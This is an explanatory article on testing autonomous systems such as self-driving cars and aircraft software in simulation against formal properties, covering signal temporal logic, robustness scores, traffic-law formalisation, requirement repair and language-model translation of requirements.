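# Testing AI-based autonomous systems in simulation against formal properties: specifications, test generation and coverage

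## What it means to test an autonomous system against a formal property

Simulation-based testing against formal properties is a way to find out whether an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a drone or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, can break one of its requirements. Engineers write the requirement as a formal property, meaning a statement exact enough for a program to check. They then run the system many times in simulation and let an algorithm choose the conditions of each run to provoke a violation. The system under test includes both its learned and hand-written parts. The research literature usually treats it as a cyber-physical system, meaning software and physical machinery that interact over time. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for working in simulation: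 such systems are often too complex for mathematical proof, and real-world trials can be too dangerous during development.

### The test loop

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second. The tester leaves the car's software unchanged but varies where the pedestrian stands, when and how fast the pedestrian walks, and how much noise the car's sensors pick up. Each thing the tester varies to provoke a failure is a disturbance, and a complete set of choices for one run is a test case. If the car needs half a second to register a pedestrian and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 5 metres before the brakes act and another 10 before it stops. The property being tested is that the gap between car and pedestrian never falls below 1 metre.

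A program called the generator picks the first test case, in which the pedestrian steps into the car's path 30 metres ahead. The simulator advances the car, pedestrian and sensors in small time steps and records the positions as a trace. Another program, the monitor, reads the trace and finds a smallest gap of 15 metres, so the property holds by a wide margin. The generator next has the pedestrian step out at 20 metres, and the smallest gap shrinks to 5 metres. Because this change brought the car closer to a violation, the generator keeps it and adds sensor noise that hides the pedestrian for a further 0.45 seconds. The car now travels 9.5 metres before braking and stops half a metre from the pedestrian. The monitor reports a violation, and the test case that produced it is called a counterexample.

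The last run violated the property even though nobody was hit, because a violation is any breach of the requirement as written. If the engineers had specified half a metre instead of one metre, the same run would have passed.

The smallest gap here determined whether the run passed and also guided the generator's search. Corso and colleagues call it the miss distance and describe it as the usual guide for searches in both driving and aviation. For properties with more parts, a measure called robustness is used in the same way.

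Testers usually need some guidance of this kind because simulations are slow and there are many possible inputs. In a drone experiment in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full simulation that reached the faulty condition took over 24 seconds, a rate of at most 3,600 runs a day on one machine. A tester who can set the sensor noise to any of ten levels at each of fifty time steps has 10⁵⁰ sequences to choose from. If only a few of them lead to failure, picking at random will probably miss them.

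*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) divides a test into four parts: the subject (the system under test), its environment, its task, and the oracle, which decides whether the behaviour is correct. Correct behaviour is easy to define for a function that adds two numbers but hard to define for a car at a crossing, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. A formal property solves part of this problem because a monitor can check any trace against it without human supervision, but someone still has to write a property that captures correct behaviour. Birchler and colleagues note that safety metrics do not always match how people perceive safety, and they argue that human judgement is still necessary.

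### Notation and the three tasks

Corso and colleagues write **x** for the sequence of disturbances over a run and **s** for the resulting sequence of states, that is, the trace. A function f turns one into the other:

**s** = f(**x**)

The function f combines the simulator and the system under test. Both stay the same from run to run, so the tester can influence the trace only through **x**. If **x** also includes the starting conditions, it describes a whole test case. The property ψ (psi) can be thought of as the set of acceptable traces, so **s** ∈ ψ means that the trace satisfies the property and **s** ∉ ψ means that it violates it. A property such as "no collision with a pedestrian" depends on the positions of both the car and the pedestrian, so testers have to run the car and its surroundings together. The term p(**x**) describes how likely a sequence of disturbances is in real operation.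 Engineers build p from expert knowledge or fit it to data.

With these symbols Corso and colleagues define three tasks. Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

find an **x** such that f(**x**) ∉ ψ

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most plausible one:

among all **x** with f(**x**) ∉ ψ, find the one with the largest p(**x**)

Failure probability estimation asks how often failures would occur:

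compute the probability that f(**x**) ∉ ψ when **x** is drawn from p

The tasks serve different needs. Falsification suits an engineer looking for unknown faults, but it can return a counterexample so improbable that the development team may dismiss it, such as a pedestrian who sprints into the road at the instant every sensor fails. Most-likely failure analysis produces a counterexample that is harder to dismiss, provided that p represents real road conditions reasonably well. It still gives no failure rate, and many rare failures can add up to a serious risk even when the most likely one looks negligible. Certifiers and insurers need the rate, so Corso and colleagues tie failure probability estimation to acceptance and certification. Estimation is also the task most exposed to errors in p, because the failure probability is computed from p, whereas a counterexample found by falsification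 remains valid whatever the true frequencies are.

### What a finite number of runs can settle

A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, such as "The gap never falls below 1 metre". A single run in which the gap reaches half a metre refutes this property, whatever happens later in the run. If the simulator is repeatable, anyone can reproduce the violation by replaying **x**.

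Passing runs cannot prove that the car will always satisfy the property, because distances, speeds and times vary continuously, so there are infinitely many test cases and some always remain untried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) quote this line in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* as the reason computer science looked for methods beyond testing. Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of black-box validation lists as an unsolved problem how sure one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. As a working standard, Corso and colleagues deem a system safe if an adequate exploration of the disturbances has found no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. This standard gives a rule for when to stop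 testing, but it does not define adequate exploration, which coverage measures address, or the threshold society ought to accept.

Liveness properties are requirements that some good event eventually happens. For example, once the pedestrian has crossed, the car must eventually drive on. If the simulated car is still standing at the crossing after ten minutes, the run has not refuted the property, because the car might move off in the eleventh minute. The same problem remains however long the simulation lasts. Refuting a liveness property with no time limit requires an argument about every possible continuation, such as a proof that the controller has entered a state it can never leave. Testers avoid this difficulty by setting a deadline. In one example from Corso and colleagues' survey, a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. A 100-second trace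 is then enough to show whether the vehicle met the requirement. The deadline has in effect turned the requirement into a safety property, with the missed deadline as the bad event.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

Falsification is testing that automatically searches for a disturbance that makes the system violate the property. Proof aims to guarantee that no disturbance leads to a violation, and it comes in two main forms. In model checking, a program explores every reachable state of a mathematical model of the system, which is usually a set of states with transitions between them. In theorem proving, people and software together derive the property from a description of the system through a series of logical steps.

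Runtime monitoring takes place later, while the real system is operating. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor as a component that receives events from the running system and compares them with the expected behaviour. On a mismatch, it can write to a log, alert the user or trigger a corrective action. A monitor cannot guarantee anything in advance, and it may not have a final answer while the run is still going on. For example, RV-BIP, a tool discussed in the paper, can return "currently true" and "currently false" as well as "true" and "false". In a test loop, the monitor does the same job on simulated traces, where a violation wastes only computing time.

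Authors define verification and validation somewhat differently. For Corso and colleagues, verification means proving that a system meets its requirements, while validation means ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose in its operating environment. They call their subject safety validation because it deals with full-scale prototypes in simulated operating environments. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2022), in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, define verification more broadly than proof, as any check of a specification, design or implementation against another such artefact, and validation as a check against what users require. By that usage, using a monitor to compare a trace with ψ is verification, while asking whether a gap of 1 metre is enough to protect a pedestrian is validation.

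### Black, grey and white boxes

Which of these methods a tester can use depends on how much they know about the system's internals. Corso and colleagues call a system a white box if someone can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a black box if its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Grey boxes lie in between. For example, a car is a grey box to a tester who knows that it contains a learned image classifier and where the classifier's output enters the rest of the software, but doesn't understand the classifier itself.

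A neural network can be a black box even to the engineers who trained it, because they can read every weight and still be unable to work out from them how the car will behave. Secrecy is another common reason for treating a system as a black box. Stanford AI Lab describes tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the researchers had no access to the simulator's state and could control it only through the seed of its random number generator. This arrangement suits organisations that do not want to reveal how their product works.

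Proof becomes impractical as the model of a system grows. A coarse model of the crossing with 100 positions and 20 speeds for the car and 100 positions for the pedestrian has 200,000 states, which a model checker can handle easily. A second pedestrian raises the number to 20 million and a third to 2 billion. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and they have standard ways to reduce it, such as merging states that differ only by swapping identical robots. These states don't yet include what the car sees. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, more than 10³⁰, and a car's camera sends far larger images to a neural network. Researchers have proved properties of small networks by analysing the weights directly, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques.

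The surroundings make proof as difficult as the network does. A proof holds for a model, and that model has to include the other road users, the weather and the sensors' blind spots. Luckcuck and colleagues found that some studies ignored the robot's environment and that others assumed it was static and known beforehand, which is often unrealistic. Proof can still be very useful for a well-chosen part of a system. In one case that Luckcuck and colleagues report, Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a ground robot's navigation method avoids both stationary and moving obstacles, and the software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. Mitsch and colleagues later derived runtime monitors from their models to detect when the world departed from the proof's assumptions. Simulation also has to represent the surroundings, but it only has to run them, which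 is much less demanding than reasoning about all their possible behaviours at once.

### What the surveys of the field found

Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed work from 2007 to 2018 that applied formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software, to autonomous robots. Of the 156 papers they examined, 63 fell within their scope. Model checking appeared in 32 of these, theorem proving in three and runtime monitoring in three. They suspect model checking dominates because it is automatic and easy to explain to outsiders. They consider testing and simulation alone insufficient for certifying such robots, but report resistance among robot developers, who see formal methods as a complicated extra step that adds little to the product.

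In a follow-up, Azaiez and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier survey, extended the period to 2024 and found 181 papers. Model checking was again the most common approach, with 130 papers, compared with 24 for runtime verification and 18 for theorem proving. They caution that their search terms named exactly these three approaches, which may have inflated the counts. Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a robot with at least one learned component, although the yearly number has been rising since 2018.

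Araujo and colleagues reviewed a wider range of work, including physical tests and simulation. From more than 10,000 search results, none later than 2019, they kept 195 studies. Fewer than a third of these stated the system's properties in a formal model or logic. Many did not rigorously measure how effective or thorough the proposed technique was, and only 20 evaluated it in an industrial context. About half of the academic case studies used small models, which were often unrepresentative of real systems. Companies may test in ways they never publish, so the count understates industrial practice by an unknown amount. Still, most published claims about these techniques, at least up to 2019, rest on academic examples.

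In their tables, fifteen of the studies used linear temporal logic, a language for the order of events, and only two used signal temporal logic, a language for real-valued quantities over time. Yet Corso and colleagues describe signal temporal logic as widely used in the safety validation of cyber-physical systems. The robot-testing and falsification literatures seem to have developed largely separately.

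The survey by Corso and colleagues sorts the algorithms that generate tests for black boxes into optimisation, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling. The first three search for failures, while importance sampling is mainly used to estimate how probable failures are. *Algorithms for Validation*, a later textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that shares several authors with the survey, treats such sampling methods and formal methods within a common framework. The survey also compares nine academic and commercial software tools. All nine perform falsification, but only the AST Toolbox, an open-source academic package, also looks for the most likely failure, and only the commercial TrustworthySearch API estimates the failure probability.

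## Writing requirements in temporal logic and measuring how nearly they are broken

A monitor can check that the gap at the crossing never falls below 1 metre by finding the smallest gap in the trace. Most requirements are harder to check because they combine several quantities with conditions and deadlines. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic (STL). Fixed rules compute a single number, called the robustness, from an STL formula and a trace. The search uses the robustness as a guide, just as it used the smallest gap in the crossing example.

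### Signal temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977. Its formulas describe the order of events, for example that every request eventually receives a reply, but not how many seconds pass between them. Ron Koymans's metric temporal logic (1990) added time limits, so a formula can require a reply within five seconds. In both languages the basic statements are simply true or false at each moment, like "a request has arrived". In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković, who wanted to monitor continuous signals, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which builds its basic statements from inequalities over real-valued quantities such as speed or distance.

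These inequalities are the atoms of an STL formula. An atom has the form h ≥ 0, where h is a quantity that a program can compute from the state at one moment. At the crossing, h is the gap minus 1 metre. The Boolean operators ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine atoms into larger statements. Three temporal operators carry time bounds [a,b], in seconds counted from the moment of evaluation:

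- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now.
- φ U[a,b] χ, "until": χ becomes true at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and φ holds up to that moment.

The temporal operator "until" is stricter than the English word. To require that a car stand still until the crossing is clear, an engineer might write (speed < 0.5) U[0,30] (crossing clear). If a pedestrian stays on the crossing for 40 seconds, a car that waits the whole time still violates the formula, because the operator also requires the crossing to clear within 30 seconds.

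Operators can sit inside one another. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list the requirements used in a yearly competition between falsification tools. One of them concerns a line of five cars, with positions y₁ to y₅:

G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8)

At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second period in which the last two cars stay at least 8 units apart must begin within the next 30 seconds. The upper bounds of 65, 30 and 5 seconds add up to 100 seconds, the length of the simulation. A shorter trace could end before the monitor had enough data for a verdict.

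### Robustness

Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas (2009) and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler (2010) gave the rules that replace "true" and "false" with a number, called robustness. In the table below, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of the formula φ at time t on a given trace.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h(t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ χ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(χ, t) |
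| φ ∨ χ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(χ, t) |
| φ → χ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(χ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] χ | for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smaller of ρ(χ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) between t and t′; then take the largest result |

A program applies the rules from the atoms outwards and takes the value at time 0. The trace satisfies the formula if that value is positive and violates it if the value is negative, because every rule preserves the meaning of the sign. An atom's value is positive only if its inequality holds. The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, which matches "and", while the larger is positive if at least one is, which matches "or". Negation flips the sign, just as it swaps true and false. The same reasoning covers "always", which is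 an "and" over many moments, and "eventually", which is an "or" over them.

The verdict stays the same if every atom's value shifts by less than |ρ| at every moment, because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs.

A robustness of exactly zero can mean that a requirement is either satisfied or violated. A car whose speed peaks at exactly 120 satisfies "speed ≤ 120" and violates "speed < 120", but its robustness is zero for both. Tool builders therefore have to choose a convention for this case.

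### A worked example: the automatic transmission

The competition's best-known model is a car with an automatic transmission, built in Simulink, a widely used program for designing and simulating control systems. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The model returns road speed, engine speed and the selected gear. One requirement limits the road speed to 120 miles per hour during the first 20 seconds:

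G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

The atom is 120 − speed ≥ 0, so the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through two runs. Each test case is a list of ten numbers: seven throttle values spread evenly over 50 seconds and three brake values, with interpolation in between. In one run, the first three throttle values are 100 and the rest are zero, so the throttle starts to close after about 17 seconds. The car peaks at 119.6 within the window, giving a robustness of about +0.4. In the other run, the throttle stays fully open and the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness is about −0.2, which makes this run a counterexample.

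A true-or-false verdict would be the same for the near miss and a run in which the car never moved. Their robustness is far apart, with the stationary run at 120, so a search can move from that run towards the near miss by lowering robustness. However, the near miss also goes over 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end, which the score does not reflect. Some researchers also measure time robustness, which is how far an event lies from its deadline.

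### Mixed scales and empty passes

Another requirement for the same car has a condition. If engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, road speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds:

(G[0,30] engine < 3000) → (G[0,4] speed < 35)

By the rule for "if … then", the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the peak road speed in the first 4 seconds. A run in which the engine peaks at 3,500 rpm and the road speed peaks at 30 scores max(500, 5) = 500. The score would still be 500 if the road speed peaked at 34.9. For the run that peaks at 30, the score doesn't depend on road speed until the engine's peak falls below 3,005 rpm, so until then it can't guide the search towards higher road speeds.

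The 500 is also misleading as a safety margin, because the run never tested the speed limit. The engine exceeded 3,000 rpm, so the limit did not apply and the run passed by default, which logicians call a vacuous pass. A stationary car idling at 800 rpm would score max(−2200, 35) = 35. The search would therefore rank the parked car as much closer to a violation than the car in this run, which was 5 below the limit.

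Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They point out that it depends on the choice of units, since the 500 becomes 30,000 in revolutions per hour. They also report that most industrial requirements have this form, with a trigger and a required response, so the problem is common.

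A condition can also distort the score of a real violation. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the same car. Engine speed must not exceed 4,650 rpm whenever throttle and brake are within their permitted ranges. At one moment the engine is about 115 rpm over the limit while the throttle is at 96.31, which is 3.69 below the top of its range. The score is the larger of −3.69 and −115, so it measures how far the throttle is from the top of its range instead of how far the engine speed is over the limit.

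Testers can rescale the quantities before comparing them, but Corso and colleagues note that this requires knowing each variable's range, which may not be known beforehand. Rescaling also only narrows the gap between the margins. In the 3,500 rpm run, dividing each margin by its limit gives 500/3000 ≈ 0.17 and 5/35 ≈ 0.14, and the larger number still hides the smaller. Zhang and colleagues argue that no fixed replacement for minimum and maximum is likely to remove the problem. They keep the parts of the formula separate and let the search learn which part to pursue, as does the later tool ForeSee.

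Quantities that take only a few values cause a different problem. Several of the car's requirements say that after shifting into a gear it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. A gear is either engaged or not, so the search has no margin to shrink. The competition tool ATheNA guides its search with a weighted mix of robustness and a handwritten measure for each requirement. According to Khandait and colleagues' table, ATheNA's developers gave robustness a weight of zero for the first-gear and fourth-gear versions of this requirement.

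### One moment decides the score

The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment of a trace. A car that reaches 119.6 once and a car that holds 119.6 for ten seconds both score +0.4, although the second has had far more opportunity to exceed the limit. A small change in the input can also shift the worst moment to another part of the trace, which creates a kink in the score that gradient-based methods handle badly.

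A common fix is to replace the minimum with a smooth function that gives every moment some weight:

smooth min(a₁, …, aₙ) = −(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ))

The tester chooses k. For n samples, the result is never above the true minimum and at most ln(n)/k below it. If ten samples all have a margin of 0.4, k = 10 gives 0.17. If only one sample has a margin of 0.4 and the others are far from the limit, the result stays close to 0.4, so the formula now distinguishes the two cars. But with k = 1, the ten equal samples give −1.9, a negative score for a run that passed. A larger k reduces the error but brings back the kinks.

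*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smooth measure sound if a positive value guarantees that the true robustness is positive, and reverse-sound if a negative value guarantees that it is negative. One earlier measure is neither, except in the limit as its parameters grow. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) achieves soundness by using approximations that never exceed the true minimum or maximum. This suits planning, where the movements must satisfy a formula. Testing needs reverse-soundness instead, because a negative value for a trace that satisfies the formula is a false counterexample. In practice, testers can search with the smooth score and then compute the exact robustness of any trace that appears to fail, which takes little computation because the simulation has already run.

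Smoothing also helps a tester less than it helps a planner. A planner that has the equations of its system can calculate the slope of a smooth score and follow it. A tester of a black box knows the slope of the score with respect to the trace, but not how the trace depends on the input.

Corso and colleagues mention another transformation, −exp(−ρ), which keeps very safe runs from producing very large values. It leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged, so it cannot recover a quantity that the maximum has hidden. It also makes scores of 400 and 500 almost indistinguishable, so a search that starts far from any violation has little to guide it.

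### Aircraft separation and traffic law

Some safety rules translate almost word for word. In Corso and colleagues' survey, two aircraft must never be closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time:

G[0,∞) ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

At each moment the robustness is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between the aircraft in feet. Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 20 feet apart vertically score 1,500, which does not reflect their nearly equal altitudes. This masking occurs even though both distances are in the same unit.

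Traffic law is much harder to translate because it was written for human drivers and courts. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote formulas for China's road traffic regulations and tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, against them. They wrote the formulas from the driver's point of view, with ready-made variables such as "a pedestrian with right of way is ahead", so the same formula works on any map. Earlier approaches often needed a new formula for each test scenario.

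Their language could express 57 of the 60 rules relevant to a self-driving car. The other three were too vague, such as the duty to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff. Only 24 rules could be tested, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks and arrow-shaped traffic lights. Apollo violated 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated test cases led to accidents. Apollo was given the true positions of surrounding objects and didn't have to recognise them, so the results concern its driving decisions, not its perception.

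The formulas specify details that the law leaves open. Article 38 lets a car that has crossed the stop line continue when the light turns yellow, but sets no time limit. Sun and colleagues require the car's speed to exceed 0.5 kilometres per hour within two time steps, and they let users change this limit. A car still short of the line must drop below 0.5 kilometres per hour within three time steps. That clause does not specify where the car must stop, so a car that stopped just past the line would satisfy it.

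The formula for green lights changes the law's meaning more, by turning a permission into a duty. In the English translation that Sun and colleagues print, vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green, but their formula requires the car to start moving if nobody with priority is in the way. They therefore list staying put at a green light as a violation, under the heading of inefficiency. This behaviour is worth finding, but the article as translated probably doesn't forbid it, so the count of 14 broken laws depends partly on how the researchers read the law.

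A system can also break a rule in several ways. Sun and colleagues' program splits a formula such as G((a ∨ b) → c) into two targets, "at some point a holds without c" and "at some point b holds without c", and computes a separate score for each. The testable laws yielded 82 targets. In three traffic situations with two versions of Apollo, the guided search averaged 16 to 25 targets per run of 420 tests, compared with 15 to 24 for random tests. Some of the 82 may be impossible to reach in those situations, so these averages do not show how many violations the search missed.

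Later work has made some vague phrases precise and tried to automate the translation. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formal version of the German rule on following distance, in which the required gap depends on both vehicles' speeds and maximum braking. It assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 10, the rear car needs 25 metres to stop and the front car 20. The gap must then be at least 5 metres, plus the distance the rear car travels before it reacts.

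*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses language models to turn German traffic rules and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026), a language model splits each rule into the conditions that trigger it and the action that would then break it. For a pedestrian crossing, the trigger is a pedestrian on the crossing and the forbidden action is driving onto it. Working out which rules apply is a separate problem. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that legal duties vary with the situation and the jurisdiction, and warns that language models can easily invent provisions when used to find the relevant ones.

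### Requirements in the engineers' own notation

Many engineers never write temporal logic. Formica, George and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, cite a series of studies which found it difficult even for expert logicians. They work instead with Requirements Tables, a feature of Simulink since 2022. Each row gives a condition, optionally how long the condition must last, and what must then be true. Their example is a steam condenser:

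| Condition | Duration | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | | pressure ≤ 90.5 |
| time from 30 to 35 seconds | | pressure between 87 and 87.5 |
| steam flow ≥ 4 | 5 seconds | temperature > 79.3 |

The last row takes effect only after the steam flow has been at least 4 for five seconds. Formica and colleagues defined a robustness-like score for such tables and used a program to build the monitor from them. They formed 60 pairs from variants of three models and variants of their tables, and found a failure in 85% of the pairs. The researchers created these variants themselves, so the result shows that the method works but doesn't measure how often industrial requirements fail.

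The tables can express less than STL. When Babikian and colleagues converted the competition's requirements, they had to leave out those with nested temporal operators, including the five-car example above. They also left out the conditional speed limit with its 30-second and 4-second windows, because a row cannot hold a duration on both sides.

An earlier tool, Hecate, starts from the checks engineers already write in Simulink's testing blocks, such as a check that a pacemaker does not wait longer than a set time for a heartbeat. *Simulation-based Testing of Simulink Models with Test Sequence and Test Assessment Blocks* (Formica, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hecate found failures more effectively than the STL-based tool S-TaLiRo on about 94% of 16 models. Hecate also took its test inputs from sequences engineers had designed, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage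 came from the way the requirements were written.

### When the formula is wrong

A counterexample shows that the system violates the formula, but sometimes the formula is at fault. Engineers may have replaced a part or retuned a controller without updating the requirement. Babikian and colleagues built a program to repair such requirements. Given a failing requirement and recorded traces, it searches for a similar requirement that all the traces satisfy. They assume that engineers have already decided that the requirement is wrong. Otherwise the method would be dangerous, because it would rewrite the requirement to permit any fault in the traces.

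A repaired requirement can hold on every trace and still be useless. In the example where the engine exceeds its 4,650 rpm limit by 115, a repair could raise the limit to 4,800, which would still be informative to an engineer. It could also raise the limit to 46,500, which no engine would reach, or narrow the condition to exclude exactly the moments of violation. Even "engine speed must exceed throttle position" fits the data, although it compares rpm with a percentage. The program therefore also rewards repairs that stay close to the original wording, avoid statements that are always true, compare only matching units and fit the observed behaviour tightly.

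They tested the program on 12 requirements from six models, with 100 traces per model. The most productive of the program's seven versions generated 972 candidate repairs. Of these, 557 held on all the traces, and 267 of those also passed the checks for trivial statements and mismatched units. An expert then examined the top ten repairs for each model under two rankings, and every list contained at least four useful ones. But the standard for "useful" was low, because it excluded only repairs that were always true or that forced a variable to a single value.

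This standard guarantees little, as one top-ranked repair shows. The original requirement kept engine speed below 4,750 rpm for the first 10 seconds. The repair dropped the time limit and applied the bound whenever the brake was between 0 and 10. All 100 traces satisfied it. But ATheNA's hand-written guide for breaking the original requirement is to open the throttle and release the brake, and the repaired version applies when the brake is released. A directed search would probably break it quickly. Babikian and colleagues conclude that an expert must review the output. It would also be sensible to run a new search against each repaired requirement.

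### From plain language to formulas

Language models could write formulas for engineers, provided that the formulas mean what the engineers intended. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that the output is equivalent to the intended formula. A well-formed formula can still fail this test. In an evaluation of the translator *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which produces linear temporal logic, 93.7% of the outputs were well formed and 86.2% passed automatic checks that a formula is neither impossible to satisfy nor trivially true, but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning.

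Requirements are harder to write in STL because they also involve numbers, units and time intervals. A requirement to be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89), after conversion to metres, metres per second and seconds. "Rises above 10,000 feet" can mean that the aircraft is above that height or that it crosses that height from below. An aircraft that starts at 12,000 feet satisfies only the first reading.

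*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 28,880 such requirements in English and Chinese, 73% of which need some calculation, and a small model trained to hand the arithmetic to separate tools. The table gives the share of correct translations for the English part of the benchmark and for about 200 further requirements that people wrote in both languages.

| Model | Automatic matching, English | Human judgement, 100 English cases | Human-written requirements |
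|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |

Automatic matching compares each formula with the reference answer piece by piece, so it rejects many correct formulas that are written differently. When people judged the formulas by meaning instead, the specially trained model's large lead over Claude Opus 4.7 disappeared. Training seems to have taught that model mainly the form used in the benchmark, although it matched a much larger model's accuracy while running on an organisation's own hardware. The general-purpose models tended to invent operators, make conversion errors or pick the wrong signal. About half of the translations were wrong, but these results date from May 2026 and newer models may do better.

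Whether a formula is too strict or too weak matters as much to a tester as how often formulas are wrong. An engineer can recognize an overly strict formula by replaying the counterexample and seeing that the car did nothing wrong, but when a formula is too weak, the system passes and nobody has a reason to look again. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, pair each generated formula with a plain-language explanation and discuss drawing it as a timeline, so that people without training in logic can check it. The explanation also comes from a language model, so it may repeat the formula's mistake. A more independent check is to run the monitor on a few traces whose correct verdict the engineer already knows, including some that should fail.

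## Describing the set of possible tests

A search can find violations only in tests that its description can express. The generator in the crossing example would never produce a cyclist, or a pedestrian who turns back halfway across, however long it ran, because nothing it varied allows for either. Engineers can describe the tests with a list of numbers, a short program, a model of the surroundings or a neural network trained on recorded traffic, and each leaves out different tests.

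### Control points

Starting positions and speeds are single numbers, so the tester can simply give each one a range. A throttle that changes over 50 seconds is harder to describe, because a continuous signal has a value at infinitely many moments. Testers therefore use the search algorithm to set the value at a few evenly spaced moments, called control points, and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe this as the standard approach in falsification tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo. In the automatic transmission example, there are seven throttle values and three brake values, so the search for a counterexample takes place in a ten-dimensional box.

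The three control points for the brake are at 0, 25 and 50 seconds. If the search sets the middle one to its maximum and the others to zero, and the signal follows straight lines between them, braking increases for 25 seconds and then decreases for 25. No setting of the three points produces a two-second press of the brake, so no search method will find a fault that only such a press triggers. Control points one second apart would allow it, but each input would then need 51 points. With ten possible levels per point, the number of test cases would rise from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰².

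The number of points needed depends on the property. In the run that broke the 120 mph limit, the throttle stayed fully open and the brake was never applied, so one value per input would have been enough to find the violation. Requirements about gear changes probably need inputs that change faster. Testers rarely know this in advance, so it makes sense to start with few points and add more before trusting a search that found no violation.

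### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

A fixed list of numbers suits a car model with two pedals better than a street, where the number of road users and their actions can change from one test to the next. Testers of self-driving cars usually start from a scenario instead. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) uses three levels of detail that Menzel and colleagues defined. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car driving fast on a straight road. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, such as a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, and may also state how likely each value is. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a speed of 15 metres per second, and is therefore a test case.

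The ranges exclude some tests that the words allowed, such as one at 25 metres per second, which is also fast. A bigger omission is that they leave out whole kinds of disturbance. Zhong and colleagues classified the search spaces of 32 test generators, published between 2016 and 2021, using a model that divides a scenario into five layers. The following totals come from counting the entries in their overview.

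| Layer | Example | Generators that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | curves, lane markings, friction | 9 |
| Traffic infrastructure | signs, traffic lights | 1 |
| Temporary changes | a construction site | 0 |
| Objects and their movements | a pedestrian crossing at some speed | 29 |
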